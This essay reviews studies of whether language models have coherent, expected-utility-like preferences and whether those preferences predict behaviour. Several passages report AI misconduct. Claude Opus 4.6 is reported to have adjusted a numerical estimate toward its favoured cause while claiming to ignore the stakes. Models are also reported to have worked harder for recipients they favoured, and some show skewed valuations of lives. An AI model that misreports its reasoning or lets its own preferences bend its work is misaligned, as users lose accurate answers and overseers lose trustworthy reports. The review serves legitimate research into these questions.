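For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, including the gift of a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. They showed 18 open-source and five proprietary models two events at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they asked it with the events in both orders. The strongest models they used, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

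A model's answers can vary from run to run, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a random utility model. It gives each outcome x a utility drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

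Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their remaining choices more accurately. Their choices also formed fewer cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if every choice were a coin toss.

The researchers then added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were one more outcome, and compared this with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The difference was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning.

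The method doesn't guarantee this agreement. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility by choices between gambles, while Mazeika and colleagues measured it by how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. An agent could obey all four axioms and still fail their test if it chose wrongly as often between very unequal outcomes as between nearly equal ones. The agreement is therefore evidence that large models treat gambles roughly as the theory requires. But the agreement is averaged over many lotteries and doesn't test independence separately.

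The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, relabelled the options or put the questions in the middle of long software logs. But Andrews calls the strength of the overall finding contested, because Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar found substantial incoherence in stress tests in 2026.

### What a forced choice hides

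The evidence on completeness is much weaker. A model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't report that it prefers neither option. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, but an agent with preferential gaps can also be decisive about most pairs, since it doesn't need a complete ranking to prefer one option to a much worse one.

A language model's choice between two options can depend on the order in which they are presented. GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. But when the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in such cases. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as the models' way of expressing indifference. They averaged the two orders, which turned "always A" into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predicted the models' other choices better.

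Indifference and a preferential gap would both produce these answers. By Savage's test, if GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, it would take the money at $3,010. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,010 and at $2,990, it would have a gap. The sums of $1,000 and $10,000 are too far apart to distinguish the two.

A good fit doesn't show whether an agent has a gap either, because the random utility model can also fit the choices of an agent that has one. For the agent with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, suppose the plain egg has a mean utility of 0 and the egg with a dollar has a mean of 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the album has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 5. The formula then predicts that the agent will almost always choose the egg with a dollar over the plain egg, and will choose the album over either egg about half the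 time. An agent with a gap would choose the same way, but the fitted model represents the gap as a very noisy utility for the album.

Other experimenters have given "completeness" different meanings. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) let models answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". They counted a violation if a model called the options incomparable or if its choice depended on the order in which they appeared. A model that could not compare two options would therefore fail if it said so, but pass if it always made the same arbitrary choice between them.

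Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, count a model as satisfying completeness if it answers with a label from the menu. Most of their models did so almost every time, but Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. This test shows whether a model follows the instructions for answering, but it shows little about the model's preferences. None of these experiments checks whether a slight improvement to one option decides the choice, so they leave Thornley's question about preferential gaps open.

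### Cycles among portfolios and wrongs

Transitivity is easier to test, and models mostly satisfy it when the options are simple. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, they checked whether it also preferred the first to the third. Eleven of the models did so in at least 95.7% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 85.7%.

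Earlier work had similar results. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which generally satisfied transitivity. The only violations came from versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions. Some of the training that makes a model useful may therefore make its choices less consistent.

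Moral choices are harder. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of one-sentence stories and asked which described the worse wrong. Each story violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers took the stories from an earlier study, in which people had rated how serious each wrong was, and sorted them into six levels of severity. They presented all 21 pairs at every level and in two orders, so every model produced 12 sets of 21 choices. They read the probability of each answer from the model's first token, and they tested each set against three standards:

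- Under the weakest, some ranking of the seven principles must agree with the model's more probable answer in every pair.
- Under the strict one, the model must also follow that ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair.
- Under the third, the model may have several transitive rankings and draw one at random for each choice.

The third standard allows some cycles. The board that couldn't settle on Zurich, Lyon or Milan would meet this standard if it picked a member at random before each vote and let that member decide. Every member's ranking is transitive, but the board's choices would still form a cycle in which each city beats another two times out of three.

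Of the 60 sets, 36 met the weakest standard, 8 met the strict one and 13 met the third. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets meeting the weakest standard and 6 the strict one. For DeepSeek V3.2, 9 sets met the weakest standard and none met the strict one. The other three models were Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. All five answered without reasoning first, because the method requires the probability of the first token.

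Even the weakest standard is demanding. There are 5,040 ways to rank seven principles but over two million ways to answer 21 questions, so a model that answered at random would meet the standard about once in 400 sets. The result also conflicts less than it seems to with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Each set contains 35 triples, and if each triple had an independent 1.5% chance of forming a cycle, about 40% of sets would contain at least one. Cycles tend to occur together, so the share of triples that form cycles in the moral choices is probably higher than 1.5%.

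Order had a large effect. Wasson and colleagues compared the rankings from the two orders for each model at each level of severity. In 26 of 30 comparisons, either the ranking or the pattern of violations changed. At one level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and as the second least serious in the other.

After the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, and all four rankings had physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. This is a reason for caution about other studies that average answers before testing them. Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders, so their figures describe a model's combined answers rather than the answer a user gets by asking once, in one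 order.

### Gambles

Tak and colleagues tested continuity and independence on small open models, including versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For continuity, they had each model choose between a certain $20 and a gamble between $30 and $10. They raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points and checked whether the model switched to the gamble only once. For independence, they checked whether a model that preferred $30 to $20 also preferred a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, when both gambles otherwise paid $10.

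Across all four axioms and in several model families, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied more often than those that answered at once. Tak and colleagues conclude that using models without reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded".

However, their questions about continuity and independence included an instruction for the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model that obeys this instruction ranks gambles by their average payout, so it can't violate independence. The questions therefore test whether the model can calculate and compare averages. They don't show whether it would choose in Allais's pattern without that instruction.

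Other tasks in the same study did not tell the models what to aim for. In one, models chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payout was 5% to 15% higher or lower. When the smaller Qwen3 reasoned before answering, it switched sharply to the gamble once the average payout exceeded the sure sum. Models that answered immediately often barely responded to the difference.

Tak and colleagues also estimated how much weight Qwen3 gives to a stated probability p, using the curve

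w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α),

which equals p when α and β are both 1. Qwen3's curve was close to w(p) = p. This is better evidence for independence, because Buchak's theory produces Allais's pattern by bending the weights, as with r(p) = p². The model's utility for money was also nearly a straight line, so it avoided risk much less than people do. An agent can obey the axioms without this last property.

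When the probabilities were unknown, most of the models behaved less like expected utility maximisers. Tak and colleagues offered the models a prize for drawing a red ball, either from an urn that was half red or from one with an unknown mixture. Most models almost always chose the half-red urn, a stronger preference than people usually show. One model seemed neutral, but only because it tended to choose based on the order of the options.

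This doesn't quite reproduce Ellsberg's paradox. A model might choose the known urn because it thinks the other urn has fewer red balls, which is consistent with maximizing expected utility. To rule this out, the experimenters would also have to offer a prize for the other colour. If the model still chose the known urn, no single set of probabilities could explain both choices.

### How the prompt changes the preferences

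A short prompt can change which gambles a model accepts. When Tak and colleagues told the smaller Qwen3 to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled. When they told it to act angry, it accepted more gambles, even ones with a lower average payout than the guaranteed amount it could have taken instead. They also added a pattern associated with an emotion directly to the network's internal activity, which caused smaller, more gradual shifts.

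Under the fear prompt, the estimated weights were so distorted that even a high chance of winning counted for little. On Buchak's account, an agent with such weights would violate independence. Yet the model's overall score on the four axioms fell only modestly. One possible reason is that the independence questions included an instruction to maximise money, which reduced the effect of the fear prompt.

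How models are asked can affect their answers as much as the mood does. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They described each model's ratings with a power curve, in which an exponent of 1 means the ratings rise in proportion to the money. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents were between 0.16 and 0.20. At 0.2, doubling a prize raises its rating by only 15%. When the same models rated all the amounts together, the exponents were between 0.87 and 0.98.

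The two methods would give the same model very different utility functions for money. Its choices between gambles were closer to the second function. As with Perrier's context-dependent agents, an observer has to know which set of preferences is active.

A model's answer may also reflect a guess about what the user wants rather than a preference. Tak and colleagues reproduce the larger Qwen3's reasoning as it chose between $20 and $30. It alternated between "Indifferent", because as an AI it couldn't receive money, and the $30, because the user might expect that answer. An experimenter who saw only the final answer couldn't tell whether it reflected a preference or such a guess.

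### Whether compliance rises with capability

On most measures, more capable models choose more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues found this trend across models of very different sizes, and GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model in the moral test. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, which included some of the newest models, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano took a gamble in at least 94% of cases when it had the higher average payout, and in at most 10% when it had the lower. The older GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time even when its average payout was lower. Most of the models showed only weak loss aversion, the tendency to count a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

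Buchanan and Foster use "independence" for a different condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is why their scores for it seem to show the opposite. In their test, the condition holds if adding a third, clearly worse portfolio doesn't change the odds of choosing the first over the second. The score is 2/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the change in the logarithm of those odds. No change in the odds gives 1, and a threefold change gives 0.5. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, while the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12.

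This comparison is misleading because the score penalises decisive models. One extra percentage point of expected return moves the log odds by about 1.48 for Gemma, but by only 0.039 for Llama. Converting the average scores with these figures, the irrelevant portfolio has the same effect as a change in return of 1.8 percentage points for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama. The conversion is rough, since it treats an average score as though it came from a single choice, but it reverses the order of the two models.

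The economic assumption that agents discount the future at a constant rate fits the larger, more capable models in *Utility Engineering* less well than the smaller ones. The larger models discount more as people do, steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. This needn't violate any of the four axioms.

Nor do the axioms determine what capable models prefer. The reasoning version of Qwen3 was nearly indifferent to risk. All twelve models in the portfolio study, which answered without reasoning, were risk-averse to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster describe them with the utility function

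V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30. Qwen3 8B, with a β of about 0.003, should choose the second. Ministral 3 8B, with a β of about 0.011, should choose the first. Either choice is compatible with the axioms.

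The effect of capability is hard to separate from the effect of reasoning before answering. Wasson and colleagues, and Buchanan and Foster, tested models that answered without reasoning first, so their results may understate how consistent the same developers' reasoning models are. On the other hand, textbooks explain how to compare simple gambles for money, and a model trained on them can choose consistently by applying the theory. They contain no such method for ranking disloyalty against unfairness, which may be why even GPT-5.2 was less consistent in comparisons of that kind.

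The newest models in these studies are at least a generation older than the strongest models of late 2026, and some are much smaller. The experiments also consist of short questions with the options written out. An agent that works for days has to find its own options and estimate its own probabilities, and its choices could be less consistent than its answers to such questions.

### Trading against a model

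Inconsistent answers can cost money if someone acts on them. According to Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), traders could exploit language models' incoherent probabilities with Dutch books and their intransitive preferences with money pumps. They also proposed correcting the models' answers after the fact, which would protect a user without retraining the model.

A trader could also exploit other quirks in these experiments. Tak and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3 what it would pay for various objects and what it would sell them for. On average its buying price was higher than its selling price, the opposite of the usual pattern in people. If it traded at those prices, it would lose money to anyone who sold it an object and then bought it back. A trader could similarly exploit a model that always picks "A" when two options are close, by choosing which option comes first.

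*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) shows that perfect training on text wouldn't remove such weaknesses. Suppose texts support a statement 60% of the time in one format and 40% of the time in another. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the statement a probability of 60% in the first format and 40% in the second. It has learned something true about who writes in each format. But the person asking a question can choose the format, so the choice is no evidence about the statement. A trader can buy a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true from the model for 40 cents in the second format, then sell it back for 60 cents in the first.

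### Training on the axioms

Andrews proposes using representation theorems to score models and perhaps to train them. The axioms in such a theorem are necessary and sufficient for meeting a given standard, so a model that passes a test of those axioms can't fail any other test of that standard on the same answers. The test only compares the model's answers with each other, so no human has to supply correct answers.

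The simplest version tests for Dutch books against the model's stated probabilities. The penalty is the largest sure loss per dollar of total stakes, and it is zero exactly when some set of probabilities fits all the model's answers. If a model gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain 50%, a trader can sell it a bet on each that pays 50 cents if it wins, charging 55 cents for the two. Exactly one bet wins, so the model loses 5 cents on total stakes of $1, a penalty of 0.05.

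A second test has the model divide budgets and uses 1 minus the CCEI as the penalty. The third checks whether one set of probabilities and one concave utility function can together explain how the model divides money between bets. A model could pass the first two and still fail this one, by stating sensible probabilities and then not using them when it invests. Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models. He suggests keeping the model in one role during each test, since its answers as a forecaster needn't be consistent with its choices as a shopper. He also suggests describing each problem in several ways and counting any resulting inconsistency as a violation.

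Some training already has this effect without aiming for it. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment in which Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts. Its forecasts also became harder to exploit, although consistency was not rewarded. This is a small example of the pressure that the coherence argument predicts. However, forecasts can be checked against what happens, while a choice between two portfolios has no right answer to check against, so the developer has to choose which preferences to train. Buchanan and Foster showed that this is possible by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B towards two different attitudes to risk. The model's choices closely matched each target.

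Andrews warns that the full theory may be too strict a standard, because some people might want a system to be wary of unknown probabilities. He also stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices between outcomes that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If it applied that rate consistently, all of these penalties could be zero, in which case training on them would not change the rate.

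## Whether a fitted utility function predicts what a model does

GPT-4o's apparent willingness to trade American lives for Japanese ones was inferred from its answers about which outcomes it prefers, and nobody has observed it make such a trade. Even if those answers are consistent, they may have little to do with how it acts when someone gives it a task. Some utility function can be fitted to any behaviour after the fact, so a function fitted to a model's answers is informative only if it also predicts what the model does elsewhere.

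### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model chose between pairs of outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. They fitted utilities to some of the choices by Mazeika and colleagues' method and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model in every domain.

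The rankings were mostly sensible. Saving more members of a group almost always ranked above saving fewer. But according to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a LessWrong post about the study, the rankings also placed people from sub-Saharan Africa well above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes at stake.

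The better prize made almost no difference. The table leaves out ties and includes the researchers' other comparisons:

| First entry against second | Share won by first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
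| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A plea for effort clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a better prize clearly improved it in none. The plea also made incident reports 66 words longer on average, and the better prize added fewer than two. The plea's effect suggests that the judges could tell good entries from bad ones and that the models weren't already doing their best. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help, and larger differences in utility between the prizes had no reliable effect.

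If trying harder didn't lower its utility, an expected utility maximiser would do its best for any prize it preferred to nothing, so it might write equally well whether the prize was a giraffe or a cockroach. But unlike these models, it would have no effort in reserve, so a plea for more effort wouldn't improve its work.

The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because harmful prizes made their writing worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. A utility function that ranked such harms far below everything else would predict the worse writing. The experiment shows that the fitted rankings didn't affect how hard the models worked, but it would be too strong to conclude that outcomes never do.

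Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the strongest models, because of the cost. In the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a reader conceded that an essay competition with human lives at stake is hard to make realistic. The reply was that a more pointed prompt might reveal to the models what the experimenters wanted to see.

### Advice, estimates and chores

In other experiments, preferences did affect behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports an experiment in which five frontier models ranked 72 possible donation recipients. When a simulated user later asked which of two recipients to support, the models' advice followed their rankings closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often when they had ranked the recipients low.

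Asking where to donate is almost the same as asking which recipient the model prefers, so the close match isn't surprising. The researchers also gave the models a reading test and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models scored higher for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One showed signs of the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they had too few runs to detect a small one.

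Preferences can have more influence when the model's answer directly settles the outcome. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user had made a bet, and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run, the good cause would get the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the bet.

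Betley and colleagues also asked models which leisure activities they preferred and, in separate conversations, asked them to choose randomly between two activities for a user. The GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they preferred, so their answers in one setting did predict their behaviour in another. In an exploratory experiment, models also worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which is hard to reconcile with the results of the writing competitions. The difference may arise because completing a transfer guarantees the outcome, whereas writing a better essay only makes it more likely.

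Models also have preferences about the work itself. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models carry out the tasks they chose. The models picked the shorter of two versions of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles in them, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for hypothetical outcomes. The choices had consequences, but we can't yet predict from a consistent ranking of tasks how a model will behave when it isn't choosing between tasks.

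### Changing the question

A fitted utility function may not predict a model's answer when the same question is asked in a different format. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) re-examines how GPT-4o values lives in different countries. On a four-point scale that required it to favor one side, GPT-4o ranked some countries' people above others'. When the researchers added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between the 11 countries.

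This doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Developers train models to avoid offensive answers, so GPT-4o might choose the neutral option and still lean one way when it has to decide. But we can't use the forced answers to predict what it will do when it is free to decline.

Khan and colleagues also gave five models survey questions with the answer options in reverse order, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. The models also rated job applicants' cover letters, and telling them to act as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. In Wen's experiment, which Andrews cites, models likewise budgeted less consistently when they played specialist roles.

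Some of this variation is useful, because someone who tells a model to act for an environmentally conscious client wants its choices to change.

### Wrong goals or inconsistent errors

If a capable model pursued the wrong goal, its mistakes should point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this by running models many times on the same tasks and dividing their errors into two parts:

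error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error.

Suppose a model's code passes a certain test in a fraction p of its runs. Its average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance, so its error-incoherence is p. A model that always fails the test scores 0, and one that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9. For coding, the measure is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen failed run would pass if repeated.

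Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, safety questions and coding. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even among runs on the same question, where longer and shorter runs were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more variable errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

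RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this isn't what "incoherence" ordinarily means, and that the results don't justify conclusions about future alignment problems. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that something unrelated to the models could explain the results.

The first objection seems right. A chess player who is determined to win may still blunder differently each game, so variable errors don't show that an agent lacks a stable goal. Consistent errors don't show that an agent has the wrong goal either, because a calculator that always rounds down has no goal.

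The tasks also had right answers that matched what developers reward. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could become the main kind as models become more capable. Their findings still limit prediction, because no utility function over outcomes can predict when a failure will happen if it often wouldn't happen again on a second run.

### Whether longer training will close the gap

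Developers increasingly train agents on long tasks whose results a computer can check, such as whether a program works. An agent that loses track of its aim halfway through will fail more of these tasks, so training should make agents more consistent. A commenter on RobertM's post found it absurd to expect models to become less coherent when the industry is competing to keep them coherent for longer.

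Some evidence supports this view. Training on forecasting results made one model's forecasts more consistent, and Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models. Hägele and colleagues found that allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models, and that averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to their number. An agent that can check and repeat its work might get a similar benefit, though it often can't undo an action in the real world.

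However, developers had already trained the reasoning models in that study by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and the models' errors still became more variable in longer runs. Those models date from 2025, and agents have since learned to complete much longer tasks. But an agent can complete tasks reliably without having one ranking of outcomes that governs every situation. Its preferences can also become more consistent even if developers didn't choose them. Wang and colleagues found that dislike of tedious work grows with capability, although developers often reward models for doing such work.

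Training might also change behaviour only in situations like the ones it covers. Utilities fitted in those situations could then predict behaviour there but not elsewhere. Training on many long and varied tasks might change behaviour in a wider range of situations, but none of these studies compares an agent's preferences before and after such training.

### Predicting costly choices

A good test would fit a model's utilities in one setting and use them to predict its choices in another, where it has to give something up to get the outcome it prefers. When nothing has to be given up, a model can express a preference out of habit or to please the user. How much it gives up for an outcome is better evidence of how much that outcome affects its choices.

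Suppose a model's answers give funding one project a utility of 3, funding another a utility of 1, and funding neither a utility of 0. These utilities predict that it will prefer a 40% chance of funding the first project, which has an expected utility of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, to certain funding for the second, but will reject a 30% chance, which has an expected utility of 0.9. Researchers could later have the model run a grant office, where it must decide which application to spend its limited time on, and see whether it switches to the first project when the chance of funding it rises above about one in three. They should write down the prediction beforehand, vary the wording, and check that the utilities predict better than a simpler rule, such as that the model follows instructions and avoids obvious harm.

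The cost of each choice also has to be clear. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models said they liked with what they did when different actions earned different numbers of coins. A model that gives up coins to read something it likes seems to reveal a preference, but Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that some models may just have been choosing between high-paying and low-paying actions. They suggest tying each cost and reward to a single behaviour.

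The closest test so far is *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), in which models played three games where each player's interest conflicts with the group's. In one, the players share a limited resource. The researchers fitted a utility function with weights for the model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimated how far ahead the model plans, how often it repeats its last move and how often it chooses at random, because otherwise a model that cooperates because it misjudges its partner would look generous.

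The preferences that Abels and colleagues inferred from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks didn't consistently predict how the models played. But a description fitted to a model's play in one game helped predict its play in the others. The researchers had also given the models 24 sets of priorities to act on, and the fitted weights broadly matched these instructions. This is better evidence for a useful utility function than any questionnaire provides, although some of the predictive success may come from the models' habits of play and not from their preferences. The payoffs also existed only inside the games, so a model that made a generous move gave up nothing it could have used elsewhere.
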